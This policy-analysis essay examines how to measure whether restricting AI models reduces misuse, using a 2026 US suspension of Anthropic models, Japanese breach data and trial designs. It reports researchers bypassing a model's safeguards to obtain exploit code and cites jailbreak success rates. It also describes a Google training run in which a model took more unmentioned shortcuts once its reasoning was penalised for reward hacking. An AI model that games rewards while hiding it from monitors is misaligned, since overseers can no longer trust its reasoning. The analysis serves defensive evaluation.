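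Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested reproduced the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, closing that loophole could not have prevented many attacks, because attackers could get the same help from other models.

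Access returned in stages, and other companies' models followed a similar pattern.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: anyone, with filters. Mythos 5: a few partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order; Anthropic suspends both models | No customers |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain partners from the Mythos 5 order | Mythos 5: a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
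| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | A short list of government-approved partners |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, a day after the department lifts its controls | Fable 5: anyone, with a stricter filter |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1: anyone. Mythos 5.1: vetted partners |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the September releases.

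Anthropic says the stricter filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It therefore still restricted use after the suspension ended, and an evaluator should treat the two as separate restrictions.

*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, who thinks the administration wanted to block everyone and used export controls because they were the legal tool available. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American users would have kept access, and the company could have compared their harmful requests with those of foreigners before and after the order. The same comparison would not have worked with breach counts, because attackers can break into companies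 in other countries.

Suspending the model worldwide left no comparison group, and the "before" period lasted only three days. Mythos 5 has no "before" period because Anthropic never offered it to the public.

### What the autumn figures count

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a blog post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), that the rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September. Johnson (2026) wrote in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents in which attackers used AI-driven hacking tools that security testers had originally built for defence. The NCSC called the rise "marked" but gave no figure for it.

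Earlier reports make the September date less clear. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts still hadn't seen one on 3 November. Perhaps the rise took weeks to become visible. The statements may also describe different things. If attackers who used to work by hand switched to AI, AI-assisted attacks would rise even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

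Japan's figures have the opposite limitation, because they count breaches whether or not the attacker used AI. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published monthly counts in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access", 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day | Breaches affecting more than a million people |
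|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

Reports were already increasing before Anthropic released Fable 5. Japan had 1,256 in the previous financial year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), or about 105 a month. In April it had 166, nearly 60 per cent above that average. The daily rate then grew gradually until September and jumped fivefold in October.

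Some of that jump may come from how Japan counts breaches. A company that outsources its data handling and its contractor may both report the same breach. On 13 November, an attack on one service, KARTE, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of them had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. Breaches at business service providers were also becoming more common. A private survey in the same article found 52 in November, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer.

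Companies must also report suspected breaches, so frightening headlines could lead more of them to check their systems and report suspicions. In October, 24 per cent of reports gave no figure for the number of people affected, up from 3 per cent in April, which might reflect more early or uncertain reports. But excluding the reports without a figure barely changes the result, as the daily rate of the rest still rose almost fivefold from September to October. Breaches affecting more than a million people also became much more frequent, and companies are unlikely to have overlooked many of those before. The rise in breaches was almost certainly real, even if the number of separate attacks grew by less than the number of reports.

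Nobody has established how many of the Japanese attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved it. The regulator's count also excludes banks, telecommunications companies and public bodies, so a wave of attacks on them would not appear in it.

American warnings provide dates but no time series. Newsweek reported on 5 December that the FBI had warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure since at least October. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) cites an earlier FBI alert, which said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the hacking tool the NCSC sees most.

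### From access to a reported breach

The response lag for a restriction on a hacking-capable model is the time between an attacker gaining access to the model and the victim reporting the attack. In that time, the attacker prepares and carries out the attack, then stays in the network until someone notices.

An attacker can get access within minutes by downloading an open model or buying access from an illegal reseller. Getting useful help from Fable 5 should take longer because of its filters, although Amazon's researchers had found a narrow way around them by the third day after its release. Preparation can also be quick. Johnson reports that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent found and exploited a weakness after 90 minutes.

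The time before discovery is the least certain part. Martin says the NCSC considers attacks with the current tools noisy and easy to detect. But someone has to be watching the network to detect them, and an intruder who moves quietly, or who picks a company that keeps poor records, could stay undetected much longer.

According to *Double Trouble*, Japanese companies have three to five days to report a breach after discovering it. This deadline alone takes up much of the 5 to 11 days that evaluators often allowed for lockdowns to show an effect. For the whole lag to stay within 11 days, a company would have to discover the breach within six to eight days of the attacker first getting access to the model. Quick, easily noticed attacks might be discovered that soon, but others would take much longer.

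If an attacker breaks in a day after getting access to a model and the victim takes another 30 days to notice, the report arrives 34 to 36 days after access. If the June suspension prevented such attacks, the missing reports would have been due between the middle of July and early August. If reports arrive 5 to 11 days after access, they would have been due between 18 June and 11 July. In both cases, the missing reports would be split between two of Japan's monthly totals. If some victims notice in a day and others in three months, the missing reports would be spread over the whole summer.

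The gap would also be small. Suppose Fable 5 would have increased breaches in Japan by 10 per cent while it was available. At June's rate of about six reports a day, the suspension would have prevented roughly 11 reports in total. A monthly count of 185 typically varies by about 14 in either direction by chance, and by more if reports come in clusters. A before-and-after analysis of these totals could not detect an effect of that size, even if the analyst knew the lag exactly.

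The lag may also grow during a surge in attacks. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some companies have turned away clients because they can't keep up with the rise in attacks, although not all companies agree that there is a shortage. Victims who wait for an investigator may discover the breach later or take longer to learn its size. Overloaded laboratories may have similarly delayed Italy's COVID-19 counts.

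Official warnings come even later. If the British rise began in September, the NCSC announced it 8 to 12 weeks afterwards. Japan's regulator first released its preliminary figures in late October, about six months after the earliest reports they include.

Because the lag is so uncertain, timing alone could link the October surge to almost anything that happened over the summer. Fable 5 returned three months before the surge, and Fable 5.1 was released one month before it, in the same month as the rise the NCSC described. Hacking tools and open models were also improving. Software makers were announcing vulnerabilities as they fixed them, and the Linux project alone patched more than a thousand in October, according to Martin. Fixes protect the companies that install them, but they can also show attackers the weaknesses in systems that haven't been updated.

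### Three explanations for the rise

Japan received 514 reports from April to June and 750 from July to September, a 46 per cent increase. This comparison cannot show whether suspending Fable 5 reduced attacks, because the model was suspended for the last part of the first period and available throughout the second.

The autumn attacks could still show that Fable 5's filters had failed, if attackers had used the model. The NCSC, as quoted by Johnson, blamed hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", and did not blame Fable 5. Resellers of API access, which lets other software use a model, might offer closed models, including Anthropic's. That would get around limits on who may use a model, but not the filters, which apply regardless of who sends a request. Resold access to Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards, would be a more serious failure.

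Attacks might also have been worse without the limits. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. According to Martin, the NCSC found that the autumn attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. One would expect these findings if criminals had no access to the most powerful models, but equally if they had no need for them because so many companies had left old weaknesses unfixed.

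Supporters can also use the argument that "it would have been worse" to defend the limits whatever the result. If attacks had fallen, they would have credited the limits, and when attacks rose, they could say that the rise would otherwise have been larger. To make the claim testable, they would have to forecast the number of attacks with and without the limits beforehand. Nobody seems to have published such a forecast in June.

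The evidence for the third explanation, that the limits made little difference, is more direct. Loui told a conference in November that many of the groups CrowdStrike tracks were doing well enough with older open models, such as the Chinese-made DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. An order to Anthropic does not stop attackers from downloading such models and running them themselves.

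Even so, the limits may be why an attacker uses an open model. If a criminal tried Fable 5, was blocked by its filters and switched to a weaker model, that would be displacement, like a move from Grok's public account to its app. The limits would still have had an effect if the weaker model made the attacks slower or less successful. To rule out displacement, an evaluator would need to know whether these groups had ever wanted to use Fable 5.

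The third explanation is by far the most likely for the June suspension, which lasted 19 days, removed a model that had been available for three days, and ended well before the rise in attacks. The evidence on the filters and on restricted access to Mythos 5 is weaker. These measures clearly did not prevent a large rise in attacks, but the rise gives little reason to think that removing them would have been harmless.

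### Attackers and defenders

Models that help attackers find weaknesses also help defenders fix them. Restricting a model therefore has two effects, which pull in opposite directions:

Net break-ins prevented = N(p − q) − D

N is the number of attacks that criminals would have attempted with the restricted model. The share that would have succeeded is p, and q is the share that succeed with the best alternative. D is the number of extra break-ins that happen because defenders lost the model. If criminals would have made 10,000 attempts, with a success rate of 3 per cent using the restricted model and 2 per cent using an open one, the restriction prevents 100 break-ins. It still does more harm than good if defenders miss weaknesses that lead to 150. (The formula assumes that criminals make the same number of attempts with either model. If the weaker model also puts some of them off, the restriction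 prevents more.)

Joshua Saxe, who writes on AI and security, argues that restrictions usually do more harm than good by this calculation. His *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), posted on the day Fable 5 returned, argues that open models are only a few months behind closed ones. Attackers can strip out the open models' safety training and retrain them for hacking, so q is close to p. Attackers also avoid closed models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse, so N is small. D is large because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Saxe would make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

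There is good evidence that the restrictions could harm defenders. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla used an earlier version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in one release of Firefox. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter in June asking the government to lift the restrictions. The harm can appear much later than the benefit. A weakness that a defender failed to find in June might lead to a breach in October or the following year, so a study of the first few weeks would count any attacks prevented but miss most of the attacks that the restrictions made possible.

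Saxe wrote that the crisis predicted by supporters of restrictions had not arrived, but breach reports in Japan multiplied three months later, which weakens that part of his evidence. His claim about open models is better supported, since the NCSC and CrowdStrike both found attackers using them.

The view of David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, supports limits. Martin reports that he expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because organisations can't yet rely on automated defences. An attacker can let an AI agent try everything and ignore its failures, but a bank that let an agent change its systems that way could cut off its customers. Better tools for finding weaknesses also do little for organisations that don't install available fixes, and the autumn attacks mostly exploited known weaknesses. If fixing is the slow part,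 withholding a model from the public harms defenders less than Saxe supposes, and the delay gives them time to catch up.

That time is valuable only if the next models are more dangerous, and they probably are. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC described a "significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built.

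The two arguments conflict less over Mythos 5 than over Fable 5. Against a company with old, unfixed weaknesses, a cheap open model is often enough, so p and q are nearly equal and a restriction achieves little. The gap between p and q should be wider for a power grid or bank that has fixed the obvious problems. Those organisations can also use a powerful model well, and vetting gives them access before attackers get it. The case for limiting access to Mythos 5 is therefore stronger than the case for the blanket suspension, which took the model away from vetted defenders for two weeks while attackers kept their open models. The case for the filters on Fable 5 falls between the two, because the filters deny criminals some help but also hinder programmers checking their own code.

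### Records that would separate the explanations

Sorting the autumn attacks by the model used would test whether the limits failed. If many attackers had used Fable 5 or obtained Mythos 5, the case against the filters or the vetting would be strong. If most had used open models, that would be evidence against such a failure, but it would not show whether the limits prevented attacks or made no difference, because attackers would be using open models in both cases.

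| Explanation | Models in the autumn attacks | What Anthropic's logs would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The limits failed | Many attacks with Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Harmful requests that got past the filters or came through stolen or resold accounts |
| Attacks would otherwise have been worse | Mostly weaker models | Many blocked requests from accounts linked to attackers, who then switched or gave up |
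| The limits made no difference | Mostly open models | Few requests of any kind from known attackers |

Anthropic could look for the pattern in the last column. It has required that customers' data from Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it can study misuse (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Some break-ins take much longer than that to discover. By the time investigators identified an account behind an attack in July, the relevant conversations might be gone unless Anthropic had already flagged and kept them.

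Anthropic could also track the accounts that sent suspicious requests between 9 and 12 June. If their users sent similar requests to Opus 4.8 during the suspension and returned to Fable 5 in July, the suspension only moved them to another model temporarily. If the accounts became inactive, their users might have given up or switched to an open model, in which case Anthropic would have no record of their requests.

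Investigators can't easily identify the model from the victim's side, because one hacking tool can work with different models. Analysts told Johnson that attackers are also increasingly writing new software for each target, which makes it harder to tell who was responsible. Investigators would therefore also need evidence from the attackers' side, such as files on computers seized by police. Any sample of attacks in which the model is known will probably be small and unrepresentative. If it comes mainly from AI companies' own reports, it will include too few attacks that used open models.

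Finding out whether the limits prevented attacks would also require measuring the gap between p and q. A government laboratory could run an open model, Fable 5 with its filters, and Mythos 5 against the same realistic test networks and compare how often each broke in. If the open model did as well as Mythos 5, withholding Mythos 5 could not have prevented many attacks. If it did much worse, the number prevented would still depend on how many criminals would have used Mythos 5 given the chance.

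The most useful change to breach counts would be to record when each break-in began, whether several reports concern the same attack, and whether investigators found signs of AI use. Japan's regulator currently sorts reports by the month they arrive. If the date of each break-in were also recorded, an analyst could tell whether October's 830 reports came from break-ins that month or from ones that began in the summer.

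## Designing a staged AI restriction so that its effect can be measured

X limited Grok and the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in a hurry, apparently without planning how to measure the results. A company with more time can plan the measurement in advance, but misuse will probably be harder to study than infections.

| | COVID-19 infections in 2020 | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| How well is the lag known? | Researchers measured the incubation period within weeks; testing and reporting delays were less certain | Few people have measured it, and it differs for each harm and each record |
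| Is the lag stable? | The incubation period barely changed; reporting delays changed with testing rules and workload | It changes when offenders change tactics or a company changes how it detects misuse |
| Who holds the data? | Public health agencies, many of which published daily counts | Mostly AI companies, with separate records at banks, police forces and websites |
| Do the actors adapt? | People did, but the virus did not try to get around a lockdown | Offenders look for a way around the limit, sometimes on the first day |
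| Are there untouched comparison groups? | Sometimes, for a few days or weeks | Rarely, if a company restricts a product worldwide; often, if it staggers the restriction |

Offenders can respond to an AI restriction by lengthening the lag between generating material and misusing it, whereas a lockdown could not lengthen the incubation period of COVID-19. For example, fraudsters who used to use each cloned-voice recording within a day may, after losing access to the voice-cloning feature, spread their saved recordings over two months. A lag measured before the restriction could then be too short afterwards, so a good design should depend on it as little as possible.

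AI companies have two advantages over the governments of 2020. They can switch a feature off for chosen users on a chosen day, and their systems can log each request automatically.

### Writing the plan first

Suppose a company offers voice cloning in 12 countries and wants to know whether restricting it reduces telephone fraud. Before restricting it, the company should write down one main outcome, such as the weekly number of confirmed frauds that used a voice cloned with its product. It should count each fraud under the country of the account that cloned the voice, because a fraudster in one country may call victims in another.

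The company also has to choose a lag window in advance, to avoid the after-the-fact matching that weakened the Spanish and Italian studies. For past cases, if the company's logs show the day someone cloned a voice and the bank's records show the days of the call and the report, the company can work out how long each stage took and choose a window that covers, say, 95 per cent of those cases. It can also name one or two longer windows as checks, in case fraudsters use saved recordings.

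The plan should also include the statistical model, the smallest effect the company cares about, the date of the final analysis and the result that would count as failure. The analysis date has to allow for the detection time, which in British Columbia was more than twice as long as the effect took to appear. The company could deposit the plan with a regulator so that nobody can quietly change it.

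Each record needs at least two dates, when the harm happened and when it was reported, so that a fraud committed before the restriction but reported after it began doesn't count as a failure of the restriction.

### Restricting randomly ordered groups in steps

In a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the restriction, but the order is random. The company could divide its 12 countries into four groups of three and restrict one more group every four weeks.

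| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| B | Open | Open | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| C | Open | Open | Open | Restricted | Restricted |
| D | Open | Open | Open | Open | Restricted |

In weeks 5–8, the evaluator compares group A with the three groups still waiting. If weekly frauds fall from 40 to 24 in group A and from an average of 42 to 38 in the waiting groups, the estimated effect is a reduction of 16 − 4 = 12 frauds a week. The evaluator then compares group B with C and D only, because A is already under the restriction. From week 17 no group is waiting, so the evaluator can't use those weeks to estimate what would have happened without the restriction.

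The steps should be longer than the lag window. If frauds take 5 to 11 days to enter the records, the evaluator can leave out days 0 to 10 of each four-week step and still have 17 days that show the full effect. With one-week steps, group B would start before group A's effect had fully appeared.

Randomizing the order in which countries adopt the restriction avoids a problem with the American lockdown comparisons, where the states with the worst outbreaks tended to act first. A country where misuse is about to fall anyway is then as likely to adopt the restriction late as early.

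It is better to assign individual countries to the four steps at random than to randomise the order of four preset regions. Four regions can be ordered in only 24 ways, so if the restriction did nothing, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that the actual order fitted the data better than any other. Twelve countries can be assigned to the four steps, three per step, in 369,600 ways, which makes such a coincidence much less likely. The company should keep each step's countries secret until that step begins, or fraudsters in the next countries could stock up on cloned voices.

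A company could instead randomize individual accounts, which would give it thousands of units rather than 12. But one gang may run accounts in both groups and use the unrestricted ones. Switching between countries is harder, although a VPN makes it possible.

### When a random order is unacceptable

Introducing a restriction in random order leaves some people exposed for longer than necessary. That may be fair when nobody knows whether the restriction works, or when the company can't introduce it everywhere at once. It would be indefensible for a restriction on images of child sexual abuse, or for a model that has started giving usable instructions for a biological weapon.

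The law can also rule out a staged restriction. The European Union's December ban on AI nudification tools came with a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Both bans also cover general systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such output when it is foreseeable. A company could not lawfully leave such a feature available in half of the EU's countries for comparison.

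An alternative is to restrict everyone at once and randomise something less dangerous, such as which blocked users see a warning or which borderline requests go to a human reviewer. This measures the effect of the warning or review rather than that of the restriction. If the company later decides the restriction is safe to lift, it can do so in a random order.

A cut-off can also create a comparison group. Suppose a company gives every account a risk score and restricts those that score 80 or more. Accounts that score 79 and 80 are probably very similar, so any difference in their later misuse probably comes from the restriction. The comparison fails if users know how to keep their scores just under 80, and it provides little information about the most dangerous accounts, which score far higher.

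If none of this is possible, the company can run a new filter silently for several weeks before it starts blocking anything, so that the filter flags the same kinds of request before and after the restriction. A silent period would be wrong for the most serious harms, so for those the company can run the filter over stored logs instead.

### An outcome that should not change

A negative control is an outcome that the restriction should not affect but that other changes probably would. For the voice-cloning restriction, it could be reports of fake online shops, which go to the same banks and police forces as reports of voice-cloning scams.

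Suppose weekly reports of cloned-voice fraud fall from 200 to 120, a drop of 40 per cent, while reports of fake shops fall from 500 to 400. Something other than the restriction has probably reduced both, perhaps a police campaign or a change in how banks record fraud. If it reduced both by the same 20 per cent, voice fraud would have fallen to 160 without the restriction. The restriction then accounts for the drop from 160 to 120, or 25 per cent.

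This calculation goes wrong if fraudsters who lose the voice feature open fake shops instead. Reports of fake shops would then fall by less than 20 per cent, and the restriction would seem to work better than it did. The negative control should therefore be something these fraudsters are unlikely to take up, and the evaluator should track the likely alternatives separately.

The company can check for displacement by tracking whether payment cards and devices from restricted accounts reappear in its other products or in countries not yet restricted. In a stepped-wedge trial, if misuse rises most in unrestricted countries that share a language with a restricted one, offenders have probably moved. To detect movement to rival products, the plan needs at least one outcome measured outside the company, such as the banks' count of all voice fraud.

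### Why the latest weeks look too good

Sorting incidents by the date they happened avoids much of the blurring that report dates cause, but it always makes the most recent weeks look better than they were, because many of the latest incidents have not been reported yet. In the table, the actual number of frauds is constant at 100 a week.

| When the frauds happened | Share reported so far | Reports so far | Corrected estimate |
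|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks ago | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Three weeks ago | 95% | 95 | 100 |
| Two weeks ago | 80% | 80 | 100 |
| Last week | 60% | 60 | 100 |
| This week | 30% | 30 | 100 |

If a company had restricted the feature three weeks ago, fraud would appear to have fallen by 70 per cent. Lombardy's COVID-19 records had the same gap in 2020.

Nowcasting estimates the true recent count from the incomplete one. In its simplest form,

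N̂ₜ = nₜ / F(d)

Here nₜ is the number of reports received so far for week t, d is the time since that week, and F(d) is the share of reports that normally arrive within that time. The evaluator estimates F from older weeks whose reports are complete. The correction is least certain for the most recent week. A count of 30 typically varies by five or six by chance, so the corrected figure of 100 varies by about 18.

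Nowcasting is also accurate only if people report as quickly as before. If publicity about the restriction raised the share of frauds reported in the first week from 30 to 50 per cent while the number of frauds stayed at 100, the evaluator would divide 50 reports by 0.3 and estimate 167 frauds. The safest course is to wait until the reports are nearly complete and treat earlier nowcasts as provisional.

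### Reporting deadlines and public databases

New laws require AI companies to report some incidents, but the deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, not when the harm happened.

| Rule | Incidents covered | Deadline | Starts when | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company providing or using the system becomes aware of the incident | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
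| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | August 2025, when the underlying legal duties began |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident | January 2026 |
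| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |

The EU entries come from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which includes the July amendments that postponed the high-risk rules, and from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code. The source for New York is the State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 gives the bill's deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the text of the law on CounselStack counts from discovery. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

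Suppose a company takes 20 days to discover an incident. California may not receive the report until day 35, while New York should have it by about day 23. An evaluator who sorted incidents by report date could conclude that the same restriction worked 12 days faster in New York. Officials could sort by incident date instead, because both states require companies to report it and signatories of the EU Code record when an incident started and ended.

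These records will be much less useful to outside researchers, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries. California lists its first summary as due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

The state laws also cover very few events. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also lists deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. Ordinary voice fraud would not qualify. The EU rules cover more events, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes their purposes as early warning and accountability,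 which depend less on a complete and consistent count.

Public databases cover a wider range of harms, but their delays are less regular. The AI Incident Database, which editors compile largely from news reports, opened in 2020 but includes events from decades earlier, so an entry can follow the event by days or by many years. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds incidents in the news automatically, so it should be faster, but its counts also depend on what journalists choose to cover. Neither seems to have a published estimate of F, the share of incidents recorded within a given time, so an evaluator can't correct the latest months' counts for incidents not yet recorded. The European Commission wants its own incident reporting to fit with the OECD's system, which could eventually make the records easier to compare.

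### Harms that happen a few times a year

Even perfect records can't show much if there are only a few events. Suppose an evaluator compares two periods of equal length. If the restriction does nothing, about half of all the events should fall in the earlier period. If it halves the rate, about two thirds should. The number of events needed to tell these apart is roughly

n = (1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − ½)²

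Here p is the expected share of events in the earlier period, which is ⅔ if the rate halves. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80 per cent power). The formula gives about 68 events, roughly 45 before the restriction and 23 after it.

| Rate before the restriction | Time needed on each side to detect a halving |
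|---|---|
| 1 a day | About six and a half weeks |
| 1 a week | About 10 months |
| 1 a month | Nearly 4 years |
| 3 a year | About 15 years |

For a harm that happens three times a year, the whole comparison would take 30 years, by which time the AI system would no longer be in use. Even if a longer history gave the evaluator the exact earlier rate, detecting a halving would still take nearly nine years after the restriction.

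A complete stop in events is much easier to detect than a partial reduction. Six events before the restriction and none in an equal period afterwards would be statistically significant, so two years on each side might be enough. Detecting a reduction of one fifth would take more than 600 events. The evaluator needs even more events if they come in clusters.

People are likely to overestimate how much a year with few incidents shows about whether a restriction works. If a harm happens three times a year on average and the restriction has no effect, one year in five will still have one event or none.

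When a harm is rare, the evaluator therefore has to count something more common. Under the EU Code, companies are asked to report patterns connected to a serious incident, including data on near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company might block hundreds of attempts at serious fraud for every one that succeeds. But as with any early indicator, the evaluator has to show that near misses are linked to the harm. A better filter could block frauds that would otherwise have succeeded, and near misses would then rise because the restriction was working.

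### When a restriction changes what evaluators can see

An intervention can also make misuse harder to see without making it rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google's training of AI models. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem.

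*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a small training run in Google's safety report. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the penalty was working.

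Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by the same 26 per cent, to 1,260. It would have mentioned 888 at the start and about 801 later, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

Google also compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop, rather than training in general. Researchers noticed the problem because they checked the solutions as well as the reasoning.

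If a company blocks requests that contain certain words, offenders learn to avoid those words, and a count of requests containing them will fall even if the harm continues. Evaluators should measure misuse using a source that the restriction doesn't act on, such as victims' reports or a human review of randomly chosen conversations.

Closer monitoring can make a successful restriction look like a failure. Suppose a restriction cuts misuse from 1,000 cases a month to 500, but on the same day the company introduces a better detector that finds 50 per cent of cases instead of 20. Recorded cases then rise from 200 to 250. The company can avoid this problem by keeping the old detector running alongside the new one. It can also plant test cases in the system each month to measure what share each detector finds.

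### What developers have published

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review, treats monitoring and access control as the two safeguards developers apply when they deploy a model. Most published figures on such safeguards come from tests rather than from changes in actual misuse.

In early 2025, for example, Anthropic tested filters designed to block requests about dangerous weapons, using 10,000 artificial prompts that tried to get around the model's safeguards. The share that succeeded fell from 86 per cent without the filters to 4.4 per cent with them. The comparison is clean because Anthropic could test the same model both ways. But real attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic's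 figure of more than 99 per cent for the stricter filter on Fable 5 is also a test result and covers one known technique.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate evaluations of how much misuse the model's safeguards cover and how well they resist attempts to bypass them. Both evaluations deal with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Such tests help show whether a safeguard can work, but the effect on harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and what they do when it refuses.

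Developers also publish counts of the misuse they have stopped. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. That number could rise because misuse grew, or because OpenAI searched more or got better at detecting it. Without an estimate of how much misuse OpenAI missed, readers can't tell from the count whether its monitoring reduced harm.

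No developer appears to have published an estimate, based on a comparison group and a lag chosen in advance, of how much an access limit reduced real misuse. Trusted access schemes would be a practical place to start. Google's report describes one called the Fairwind Program, and Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos 5. If more organisations qualify than a company can admit at once, it could admit them in a random order and compare how quickly those admitted and those still waiting fix serious weaknesses. This would measure how much withholding a model slows defenders, without giving any attacker access to it.
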